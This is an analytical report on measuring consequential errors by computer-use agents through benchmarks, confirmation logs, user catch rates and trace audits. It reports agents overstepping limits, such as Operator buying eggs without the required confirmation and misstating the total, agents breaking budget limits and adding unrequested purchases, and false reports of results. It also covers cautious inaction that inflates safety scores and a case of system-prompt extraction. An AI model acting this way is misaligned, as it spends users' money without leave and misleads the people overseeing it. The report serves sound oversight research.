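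AutoElicit shows most clearly how much task selection can change an error rate. For Claude 4.5 Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks on which the agent had caused no harm in any of five ordinary runs. A language model then proposed a plausible harm and slightly reworded the instruction to make that harm more likely, without asking for it. If the agent still behaved safely, the model revised the wording and tried again. On tasks involving the operating system, Haiku eventually caused harm for 72.5% of the starting instructions.

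Haiku's base rate is somewhere between zero and 72.5%. Zero is too low because the researchers chose the tasks for their clean results, and a task that goes wrong one time in five still has about a one-in-three chance of five clean runs. The 72.5% is too high because it counts an instruction as harmful if any of up to ten attempts succeeded. It also includes some false alarms, since human reviewers upheld only about four in five of the successes they checked.

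The other benchmarks selected tasks in a similar way. Shayegani and colleagues refined their tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably provoked the behaviour. Yang and colleagues ran candidate tasks repeatedly and mostly kept those that triggered a risk often. They also made some risks easier to trigger, because the agents of the time struggled with the original tasks.

Converting such a figure to a base rate requires knowing how often the dangerous situation occurs in ordinary use. Suppose one booking in 500 contains a conflict like the hot tub's, and the agent goes ahead in 40% of those cases. The conflict would then cause 0.8 errors per 1,000 bookings. If one booking in 50 contained such a conflict, it would cause eight errors per 1,000. The benchmarks estimate the 40% but not how common the conflicts are, and the base rate would also include errors on tasks without a trap.

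Provoked errors are still useful for finding weaknesses and checking whether a fix works. Jones and colleagues took 117 instructions that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful for a Claude model and ran each one three times on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the instructions led to harm at least once, so the weaknesses were not limited to one model. A provider can also give its reviewers known errors and see how many they catch. This is rarely possible with natural sessions because they contain few errors.

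### Results for 2026 models

SEAM, from November 2026, covers newer models than the four benchmarks above. Each of its 600 scenarios has a harmful version and a harmless one that differs in a single fact, such as a tub at 32 °C instead of 40 °C. Comparing the two versions shows whether a cautious agent spotted the danger or simply left the work undone. The main results use the 450 scenarios in which the agent has to open the pages with the relevant facts.

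| Agent and reasoning setting | Harmful version carried out | Harmless twin completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0.2% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 3.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 0.2% | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high | 17.5% | 93.0% |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 37.8% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, off | 91.6% | 99.6% |

The best Claude and GPT results are far below the rates in the older benchmarks, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Some of the apparent caution is inaction. At its high setting, GPT-6.1 Sol looped until it ran out of steps in 93% of the harmful runs, so its 0.2% rate is weak evidence of good judgement. Claude Opus 5.5 has the more convincing result, but even zero harmful bookings in 450 independent runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.8%. The uncertainty is larger than that because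 the scenarios reuse 150 underlying conflicts.

One part of SEAM comes close to ordinary shopping and tests for errors that can happen without an attacker or an unusual medical condition. For 47 of the conflicts, Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety problem with a budget or similar limit, such as a rule against tours above £250. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning on broke the limit in 92.6% of runs when it appeared only on screen, and in 38.5% when the user's instruction stated it.

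Closed models can also have high rates on provoked tasks. Jones and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 with the starting instructions that had caused Haiku's most severe harm. The search succeeded for 80% of the instructions involving the operating system and 70% of those involving several applications, though these results had received only preliminary human checks.

OpenAI's 100-prompt test counted harmful errors on tasks resembling expected use, and none of these tests of 2026 models does the same. ClawBench has realistic tasks but measures completion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of them, but failures in the benchmark include runs in which a bot check blocked the agent or the agent stopped just before submitting, and neither leaves the user with an unwanted order. SEAM counts harmful bookings, but only on tasks with a trap. A provider may have run a newer equivalent of OpenAI's test,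 so anyone judging a current agent should look for one in its system card and ask the provider if there is none.

The price of model calls is not much of an obstacle to a larger test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive model on ClawBench, cost an average of $7.51 per task. At that price, the 3,000 prompts needed to rule out an error rate above one in 1,000 would cost about $22,500, not including pay for the people who write the tasks and check the results.

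## What a confirmation log can and cannot show

Once people are using an agent, its provider no longer writes the tasks and seldom learns the outcomes. But whenever the agent asks for confirmation, the user can compare what it is about to do with what they wanted. The provider records these requests and the users' answers in a confirmation log. A refusal suggests that the agent was about to make a mistake, but the share of requests that users refuse is not an error rate, because a careful agent with attentive users can produce the same share as a careless agent whose users approve nearly everything.

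### What to record

The grocery order with twelve cartons of oat milk shows what a useful log entry would hold. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry for the grocery order |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Place an order for 23 items at the user's usual shop, $84, delivery on Thursday evening |
| What the user saw | A list of the items, with "Oat milk × 2" on the ninth line, and the total |
| Answer | Approved |
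| Edits | None |
| Time taken | Four seconds |
| Action then executed | One order, with the shop's order number, final basket and final total |

The second field should be an exact copy of the screen, because whether the user had a fair chance to notice a problem depends on the wording. "Oat milk × 2" is accurate for an order of two six-carton cases, but a user who wanted two cartons would see nothing wrong. In an example in OpenAI's Operator system card, the agent reports that it has selected all the emails under one label and asks whether to delete them. The number of emails isn't included in the question. If the log recorded only "user approved deletion", a reviewer could not tell whether the user could have spotted a wrong selection.

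Besides approving or refusing an order, users may correct the basket, take over the browser, cancel the task or never reply. If a user changes twelve cartons to two, the provider should count the edit as a caught error, just as it would a refusal. A request that expires while the user is asleep also prevents the order, but it should not count as a catch because the user didn't notice an error.

The time a user takes to confirm is informative mainly when it is short. A user who confirms after one second has not read all 23 lines. A long delay may mean that the user checked every item or was away from the phone.

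The last field should come from the website's response, such as an order page, not from the agent's account of what it did.

### From needing a confirmation to carrying out the action

An action passes through four stages: it needs a confirmation, the agent asks for one, the user answers, and the agent carries out the action.

A written policy determines which actions need confirmation. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces OpenAI's instructions to Operator, which Johann Rehberger obtained. The instructions required approval before the final step of any task with outside effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart.

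Policies now vary between products. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI replaced a single policy built into the model with one that developers can adjust, alongside fixed rules for high-risk actions. Confirmation recall depends on the policy in force, so a recall figure means little without it. If an agent usually fails to ask about small orders, for example, a developer could raise its recall by exempting orders under $20, and users would still receive the same wrong items.

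A confirmation log records only the requests the agent makes at the second stage. To calculate recall, the provider also needs the denominator, which is the number of actions that should have led to a request.

The catch rate is calculated only from the user's answers about wrong actions. The log records the same word whether the user approved a correct order or an incorrect one, so it doesn't show which approvals were mistakes.

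Even when a user checks an order carefully before approving it, the result can differ from what they approved. The shop may replace an item or raise a price between the approval and the order. The agent may also submit the order twice, so that one approval leads to two payments. The provider should therefore link each approval to every committing action that follows from it, and compare the approved basket with the final one.

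### OpenAI's figures for confirmation recall

OpenAI has published recall figures since Operator's release. In the first test, which covered 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the agent asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI (2025) reran the test on a version of Operator built on its o3 model and reported 94%, and the agent asked before every financial transaction in the test set. Later figures appear in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), GPT-5.4 card, *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

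| Published | Agent or model | General recall | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator (GPT-4o) | 92% | Not given | Not given |
| May 2025 | Operator (o3) | 94% | 100% | Not given |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 98% | 99% |

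The general figure has hardly moved, but the rows are not strictly comparable. OpenAI introduced a new version of the test with GPT-5.4. Even before that, the July 2025 card reported 90.8% for the GPT-4o Operator and 92.1% for the o3 version, roughly one and two points, respectively, below the figures published earlier for the same agents. Differences that small between two models therefore shouldn't count for much, especially since chance alone gives a result of 92% on 607 tasks a 95% interval of about 90% to 94%.

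The scoring also has errors. OpenAI called ChatGPT agent's 91.0% an underestimate, because a large fraction of the apparent failures were false negatives. Presumably the agent had asked for confirmation in those cases but was scored as if it hadn't.

The perfect scores also need some caution, because OpenAI did not report how many financial transactions the o3 test included. If OpenAI had spread the 607 tasks evenly, each category would have had about 30, and an agent that requested confirmation in all 30 could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. The evidence for ChatGPT agent is stronger, at least for messages, since a score of 99.9% requires at least several hundred trials. If the test resembled ordinary use, GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% on financial transactions would mean that one purchase in 50 went ahead without a confirmation request.

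OpenAI ran a much smaller check for leaks of private data, which an agent can cause by typing the data into a form. Its staff manually tested ChatGPT agent on eight high-risk tasks, and the agent never mistakenly shared the data without a confirmation. Eight successes in eight tasks can't rule out a failure rate of 30%.

Recall is also a weak target because an agent could score 100% by asking before every click. The GPT-5.4 card lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the behaviours OpenAI checks on samples resembling real traffic. A provider should publish a figure for unnecessary requests beside recall, because people who receive dozens of them will probably read the important one less carefully.

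### What a 90% reduction would require

OpenAI did not publish the calculation behind its claim that confirmations cut Operator's risk by "approximately 90%", so the following reconstruction is an inference.

Let r be confirmation recall and d the catch rate. Users can stop an erroneous action only if the agent asks about it, so they stop a share rd of the errors, and the share that still takes effect is

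1 − rd.

A 90% reduction requires rd to equal 0.90. If r is 0.92, d must be 0.90 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.98, which means users would have to stop about 98 of every 100 erroneous actions the agent showed them. The table applies other catch rates to the 13 errors in OpenAI's 100-prompt test.

| Catch rate | Reduction in errors at 92% recall | Errors left per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 1.3 |
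| 80% | 74% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 46% | 7.0 |
| 20% | 18% | 10.6 |

OpenAI did not report a catch rate. The 92% figure is close to "approximately 90%", which suggests that OpenAI may have treated every confirmation request as if it prevented the error. That would set d at 1.

On a more favourable reading, "risk" may give extra weight to severe errors, and the agent may ask more reliably before actions that could cause them. If recall on those actions were 98%, users would need to catch only 92% of the errors to achieve a 90% reduction. Even with perfect recall, they would need to catch 90%. Confirmations might also help in ways the formula leaves out. For example, an agent that has to summarise an order before placing it may notice its own mistake.

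The formula also needs recall on erroneous actions, but OpenAI measured recall on all actions that require confirmation. The two may differ because one misunderstanding can cause both the error and the missing confirmation request. For example, if an agent mistakes a "Continue" button that places an order for one that opens a review page, it has no reason to ask before clicking.

An agent with an average recall of 92% could still fail to ask about many of its errors. Suppose 10,000 actions need confirmation and 100 of them are errors. If the agent asks about 9,150 of the 9,900 correct actions but only 50 of the errors, its overall recall is 92%. Half of the errors then take effect, even if users catch every error they are asked about.

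### Two worlds with the same log

The next example compares two hypothetical worlds. In both, 10,000 actions need a confirmation. The agent's recall is 92% for both correct and erroneous actions, so it asks about 9,200. Users refuse 92 of these, all erroneous. The worlds differ in how often the agent errs and how often users notice.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are errors | 1% | 5% |
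| Catch rate | 100% | 20% |
| Errors in total | 100 | 500 |
| Errors the agent asks about | 92 | 460 |
| **Refusals in the log** | **92** | **92** |
| Errors that users approve | 0 | 368 |
| Errors with no request | 8 | 40 |
| **Errors that take effect** | **8** | **408** |

World B has 51 times as many errors that take effect as World A, but its log contains the same number of requests, approvals and refusals. The error rate among actions carried out is 0.8 per 1,000 in World A and 41 per 1,000 in World B. A log a hundred times as long wouldn't distinguish the two worlds, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the 1% refusal rate they share.

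A rise in refusals is just as ambiguous. The agent may have become worse, or a clearer confirmation screen may have helped users notice errors they used to approve. In the second case, the provider has made the product safer, even though the rise in refusals suggests the opposite.

If the provider can measure the catch rate separately, the log becomes much more useful. Under the same assumptions, the number of errors that take effect is

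refusals × (1 ÷ rd − 1).

With 92 refusals, 92% recall and a catch rate of 50%, that comes to about 108.

A user may refuse a correct order because they have found the item cheaper elsewhere or no longer want it, so not every refusal marks an error. If all 92 refusals were changes of mind, the log would be consistent with an agent that made no errors, but also with one whose users approved every error they saw.

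### The eggs, and other errors missing from the log

In February 2025, a Washington Post columnist asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. According to the columnist's account, which NZ Herald republished, they let the agent search by signing it in to grocery services where they had saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart, another grocery service. The columnist walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later their credit card app showed a purchase.

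The columnist had asked Operator only for a search, but it bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. A tip, a priority fee, delivery, service and a bag brought the total to $31.43. OpenAI's policy required a confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

A confirmation log would contain no entry for those eggs. The columnist learned of the purchase from a card company alert, and someone without such alerts might have found out only when the eggs arrived. Operator also gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen hid some of the fees. If it had asked for approval and quoted that figure, the user would have approved a price $11.75 too low, and the log would show a normal request and approval.

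Even a careful user may not catch an error if the agent's summary is faulty. The user usually sees the agent's description of the action, perhaps with a screenshot, and the agent bases that description on the same misunderstanding that led to the error. If it has mistaken one Maria for another, it will ask whether to send the payslip to Maria. A provider can reduce the problem by copying the recipient's full address or the final total directly from the page into the confirmation request.

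Many users also approve without reading. Their approvals look like any others in the log unless they come implausibly fast, and a cutoff for "too fast" will also flag some people who know their weekly order well.

A user may give an agent standing permission for some actions, such as paying any bill under $50. Walmart's planned spending limits for agents would work similarly. Actions taken under such a permission need no confirmation, so they don't lower recall, but they can still be errors. As users come to trust an agent and grant it more of these permissions, the log covers a smaller share of what the agent does, and refusals may fall for that reason alone.

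The confirmation log also misses false reports. If the agent says it requested a refund but never did, there was no action for the user to approve. If a parking site rejects a payment that the user approved, and the agent then reports the parking as paid, the log shows only a proper approval. The user confirms an action before the agent takes it, so confirmation can't prevent a false report of the result.

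Users sometimes stop an error before the agent asks for confirmation. On sensitive sites such as email services, Operator had a "watch mode" that paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. A user who was watching could take over on noticing a mistake. Unless the provider also records takeovers, it will underestimate how often the agent was about to err.

### How well people check an agent's work

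A confirmation log does not show the catch rate. Studies of people supervising agents suggest it could be well below 98%, though they mostly measure related skills, such as finding a mistake in finished work.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each. The studies used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that lets people edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. In the first study, employees of a large technology company, all familiar with AI agents, supervised three tasks at once. The researchers excluded attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, then checked what each person and agent had produced together.

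| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every appetiser with tuna on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

Although a person oversaw the agent, 16 of 31 attempts ended with a wrong result. The other 48% is not the rate at which people caught errors, because some correct results involved no agent error and the researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors. The pizza task, which is the closest to a purchase, had the fewest failures, with only one. In that attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the agent wrote in its log that the basket held three items. The participant read this and believed it, but the basket held only two.

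In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary that set out the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had worked in a reasonable way.

The researchers then built a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the old interface, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than people using the old interface. With 12 participants, these estimates are rough. Still, a provider can't conclude that a confirmation screen has raised the catch rate just because users like it and answer it quickly.

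Programmers checking code have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any outward sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that participants were confident while missing the silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. The oat milk order is also a silent defect, since its total looks right. Someone approving a purchase has fewer ways to check than a programmer, who can at least run the code again.

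*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also drew on interviews with 12 people and observations of their everyday AI use. They could describe paying less attention to an agent, but often didn't recognise the lapse at the time. Asking users whether they read a request before approving it is therefore unlikely to give a reliable answer.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of web pages designed to manipulate their visitors, reports the most encouraging result. Participants who supervised an agent "almost always examined and confirmed" its actions when it explicitly prompted them, for example before an order. They also avoided more of the manipulative designs than participants who browsed alone. But supervision narrowed their attention to the path the agent had chosen, and they became less aware of the manipulation around it. A person could therefore check a proposed order carefully and still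 miss a pre-ticked warranty at the edge of the page.

All these people knew that researchers were studying them. Someone answering their fortieth request of the month on a train probably checks less carefully than they did. But study participants rarely spend their own money, and people may check more carefully when they are buying themselves a $2,000 sofa than when they are doing a task for a study. The share of errors that users catch in everyday use probably varies a lot with the price and how visible the error is, so a provider should measure it separately for different kinds of action.

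### Confirmations as a safeguard

Confirmations are still worth keeping. At a catch rate of 50%, they would prevent nearly half of the errors, often before anything irreversible happens. Users can also check things that nobody else can, such as which Maria they meant. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues for a checkpoint when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope, as one of several controls alongside a preview of the plan and a way to interrupt. A confirmation request before the Instacart order would have given the columnist a chance to refuse the $31 eggs, even if the request had shown the wrong total.

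OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether a confirmation policy helps. OpenAI gave its models simulated everyday work tasks involving email, messaging, browsing and sales software. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI compared the models with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user.

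| Model and outcome | Without the policy | With the policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all unintended outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all unintended outcomes | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% | 37% |

The policy made a large difference to Sol and a small one to Astra, which had far fewer bad outcomes to begin with. Astra's rate of leaking data was slightly higher with the policy, at 4.5% against 4.3%, though that may be chance. These reductions should not replace the 90% in a calculation for real users, because the tasks were adversarial and OpenAI did not describe how anyone answered the models' requests. An agent can avoid an unauthorised transaction in such a test by asking, even if a real user would not have noticed that the order was wrong.

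Confirmations also take up people's time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A provider choosing between two confirmation policies should therefore compare how many requests each sends as well as how many errors it stops.

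### Finding the catch rate

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the quality of human oversight as measurable from behaviour. The most direct way to measure it for confirmations is to plant errors. Users first agree to a trial in which some requests will contain deliberate mistakes. At a random point in the following weeks, the agent proposes an order with an error, such as the wrong quantity or delivery date. If the user approves it, the software blocks the order before it reaches the shop, explains the test and offers the correct basket. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that users stop.

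The planted errors should copy real ones from pre-release tests, in roughly the same proportions. Obvious errors, such as a basket with 400 cartons of oat milk, would make users seem better at catching mistakes than they are. The provider should also plant few errors per person, because someone who has just met a fake error will check the next request more carefully. Even then, people who have agreed to such a trial are probably more alert than other users, so the result is best read as an upper estimate of how often users catch errors.

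If users stop 100 of 200 planted errors, the catch rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 57%. A provider with many users can manage 200 planted errors, but that is too few to estimate separate catch rates for purchases, messages and deletions.

The provider can estimate how many refusals mark errors by asking a sample of users why they refused, with answers such as "wrong item", "too expensive" and "changed my mind". Suppose 60% of the 92 refusals in the two-world example, or about 55, turn out to mark errors. With a catch rate of 50%, the agent must have asked for confirmation of about 110 errors. At 92% recall, it made about 120 errors in all, of which about 65 took effect. Using the two ends of the interval for the catch rate gives a range of about 50 to 84 errors that took effect, which is still much narrower than 8 to 408.

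Asking users questions after they approve an action can show whether they took in what they saw. The provider can check the answer to "How many cartons of oat milk did you just order?" but not to "Did you read the list?" If it asks before the agent places the order, a user who notices a mistake can still cancel, but the question then becomes an extra safeguard, which changes what it measures. Asking again after delivery can reveal errors that nobody could have spotted on the screen. Annoyed users may be more likely to reply, so the provider should report how many users it asked and how many answered.

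To find a purchase like the eggs, the provider has to log every committing action, whether or not the agent asked first, and record which policy or standing permission applied. Planted errors and questions about requests will not reveal such a purchase. The provider can detect many committing actions from order pages and the data the browser sends. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company already runs automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour on all of Astra's work with tools for outside customers, so the computing required need not be prohibitive. In the two-world example, the log would contain the 800 actions that needed a confirmation and never got one. Reviewers could then examine a sample of these to find out whether errors are more common among them than among the actions users approved.

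## Auditing agent traces for errors that took effect

The trace of the Instacart egg purchase would contain the search, the checkout page and the click that placed the order, even though the purchase would not appear in a confirmation log. An auditor who reads traces can therefore find errors that no user had a chance to stop, as well as wrong orders that a user approved. Auditing traces is slow because errors are rare and because a trace records what the agent did, which sometimes differs from what happened on the website.

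### Finding the committing actions

Searching the action log for clicks on buttons such as "Place order" or "Send" finds only some committing actions. It misses forms that the agent submits by pressing Enter and clicks logged only as screen positions. It also misses orders on some sites because the button that places them is labeled "Continue".

The browser's network requests are a better guide if the provider stored them. To place an order, a page normally sends one of the request types meant for changing something (POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE), but pages also often send these for other reasons. In 1,224 agent runs on ClawBench, Zhang and colleagues counted 177,687 such requests, excluding the final ones that would have committed a task. Tracking and advertising made up 57.1% of them, and another 41.5% were mostly bot checks and data lookups. Only 0.2% changed a basket or similar state. The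 agents reached the final request in 111 runs, so there was about one committing request for every 1,600 others.

Nobody can sort through all the traces by hand. Orders on a given site tend to go to the same web address, so a provider can list those addresses for its most popular sites and search the traces for them. For other sites, a language model can pick out likely committing actions from the screenshots, and a person can check some of the sessions in which it found none. The total number of committing actions found is also the denominator for confirmation recall.

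### From a click to an effect

An order can fail at several points after the model outputs a click. The program has to perform the click, the page has to respond, and the browser has to send a request that the site accepts. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) explains that the browser packs a form's contents into a request, which an extension can still cancel or redirect before it is sent. If the request reaches the site, the site may still decline the card. Many sites return the refusal with the same status code as a successful page, so it may not be visible in a network log that omits the page's contents.

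| Evidence in the trace | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A logged click on "Place order" | The model chose to click there | The program never performed the click, or the page had shifted |
| A request containing the order details | The browser tried to send the order | The site rejected it |
| A page with an order number | The site accepted the order | The site later cancelled it, or accepted a second one |
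| The order in the account's history | The site recorded the order | The shop changed the items afterwards |

Suppose a trace contains two clicks on "Pay", eight seconds apart. The page may have disabled the button after the first click, the shop may have ignored the second request as a duplicate, or the shop may have charged the customer twice. Only the double charge is a consequential error, but the screenshots can look the same in all three cases.

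A page that loads late can hide a purchase that went through. If an agent clicks "Place order" and still sees a spinning wheel five seconds later, it may report that the purchase failed. The order page may appear just after the last screenshot, and a user who trusts the report may buy the same thing again. A provider can save another screenshot some seconds after every committing action, or have the agent open the order history before the session ends.

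A script on the web page can record an agent's actions without relying on the agent's own log. *Harness Matters* (2026), a security study of web agents, used such a script on each test page to log which element the agent clicked or what it typed into which field. A provider that controls the browser could run a similar script on a shop's pages. The provider would then know which button the agent pressed, but not whether the shop accepted the order.

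Some traces lack a screenshot of the decisive page because the provider never stored one or has deleted it. These sessions are unlikely to be a random sample. A provider may pause screenshots while the user types a card number, which happens just before many purchases, and users may be more likely to delete a session that went badly. Excluding these sessions could make the agent look better than it is.

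Auditors should be able to answer "took effect", "did not take effect" or "cannot tell", and should publish how often they chose "cannot tell". If they find six errors among 3,000 committing actions and cannot judge another 90, the error rate in that sample is between 0.2% and 3.2%.

### Anthropic's sample of a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines the actions of agents that businesses had built on the company's models. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API. A tool call is a single request by the model to use a tool, for example to run code, query another service or send a message. Claude classified each call using the agent's instructions and the conversation history.

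Based on Claude's assessment, 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for human approval.

The 0.8% is the share of actions that were irreversible, whether or not they were mistakes. It includes emails to the right customer as well as emails to the wrong one. It comes to about 8,000 calls, and Anthropic did not report how many of them were mistakes. If one in 100 was, the sample contained 80 irreversible errors, but the share would still be 0.8% if there were none. The figure also leaves out errors that someone could reverse by spending time or money.

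The figure is also weak evidence about shopping, because nearly half of the calls were for software engineering and no more than a few percent were for e-commerce. Anthropic sampled calls instead of sessions, so an agent that makes hundreds of calls to finish one job counts for more than an agent that makes five.

Anthropic had no reliable way to link calls into sessions, so a payment could look correct even if the agent made the same payment again a minute later. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered had gone through, or whether an action was real or part of a test. It believes many of the apparent data thefts were tests.

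The researchers could not read the sampled data because of privacy limits, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, the estimates may also be too low, because a customer may have staff who review the agent's work outside Anthropic's view. Humans were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

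Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it work with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. Among users with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so many of them were still watching it work.

These figures are about coding, where users can often test the result before anyone relies on it. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions also examined Claude Code. People may be slower to let an agent spend their money without asking. If they eventually do, auditors will have to rely more on traces.

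### How an automated judge reads a trace

Deciding whether an action was wrong is harder than deciding whether it was irreversible. In the Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues' automated judge, a language model first turns the user's request into separate criteria, such as finding the face wash that a magazine rates best and buying it on Amazon. The model does not see the agent's work at this stage. In earlier versions, one model wrote and scored the criteria at the same time, and it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.

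The verifier then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. Looking only at the last few screenshots could miss the words "case of 6", which may have appeared on a single page early in the session. The verifier scores the criteria once from the agent's text alone and again with the screenshots, and a discrepancy suggests that the agent invented something. If the agent's account conflicts with a screenshot, the verifier relies on the screenshot. It then applies the reasonable-user standard to reach a final verdict. One typical session, with 47 screenshots and three criteria, took 65 calls to language models.

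Criteria written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do without being asked. In one run, the agent was asked to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at Amazon and AutoZone, but it also put the sensor in a basket, which no criterion about shipping would have caught. The verifier therefore checks the session separately for purchases, enrolments and other lasting changes that the user did not request. It found between 0.2 and 2 of these per 100 runs, depending on the agent and the benchmark.

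The annotators for *CUARewardBench* marked bad actions even in runs that succeeded overall. Human auditors also need to check separately whether the agent went on to buy the extra item.

The verifier's kappa with in-house experts' labels was 0.64 on 140 runs. Its kappa with outside annotators' labels was 0.58 on 106 runs, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between the annotators. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

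That conclusion is somewhat generous. The 0.58 uses labels that the annotators gave after seeing the verifier's reasoning, and kappa with their original labels was only 0.39. The annotators had missed real failures, so part of the increase comes from correcting their mistakes, but the 0.58 does not measure independent agreement. The 0.64 comes from runs that the designers had also used to improve the verifier.

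For an audit, it is more useful to know which kinds of mistakes the verifier makes. It flagged 99% of failed runs in the first set and 92% in the second (its sensitivity), but it correctly passed only 68% and 69% of successful runs (its specificity). This balance suits training an agent, where rewarding a failure does damage. In ordinary use, most sessions presumably go well, and the verifier would flag nearly a third of those.

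False flags can be an even worse problem for a judge that looks for side effects. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs and mark those with unnecessary actions that could have unintended effects. They then tested a judge built on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Depending on how the judge saw the final page, it found between 32% and 76% of the marked runs, but only about 7% of its flags were correct. Newer models probably do better, but false flags easily outnumber true ones when what a judge looks for is rare.

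### How many sessions to read

Auditors can avoid the judge's mistakes by reading a random sample of sessions themselves. If a share p of all sessions contains an error, the chance that n random sessions contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fraction p of sessions contain an error, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n sessions is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), which is close to 3 ÷ p when p is small. If one session in 1,000 contains an error, auditors have to read about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The same formula gives the upper limit of 3 ÷ n on the error rate when a sample contains no errors.

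This assumes that the auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise 80%, they need about 3,750 sessions, and finding no errors in 3,000 rules out only rates above one in 800.

Even careful reviewers miss defects. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently reviewed 80 simulated conversations with a coffee-ordering agent. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, including eight that both flagged. They disagreed on another eight, and in seven of those, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

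Reading traces also takes a long time. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges, three people labelled each run separately and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. The labelling and review took roughly 800 hours in all. At ten minutes per session, one auditor would need 500 hours to read 3,000 sessions.

### Correcting the flag rate

An automated judge can process every session, but the share of sessions it flags is not the error rate. Suppose 0.2% of 100,000 sessions contain a consequential error, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%.

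| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an error | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sessions without an error | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| **Total** | **1,158** | **98,842** | **100,000** |

The judge flags about 1.16% of sessions, nearly six times the true error rate, and only 14% of its flags are right. Even so, its specificity is much higher than that of any judge described above.

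If the provider knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, that is (0.01158 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.2%. The numerator is the flag rate minus the expected rate of false flags. Since most of the flags are false, a small mistake in the specificity changes the result substantially.

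| Assumed specificity | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 99.1% | 0.33% |
| 99.0% | 0.20% |
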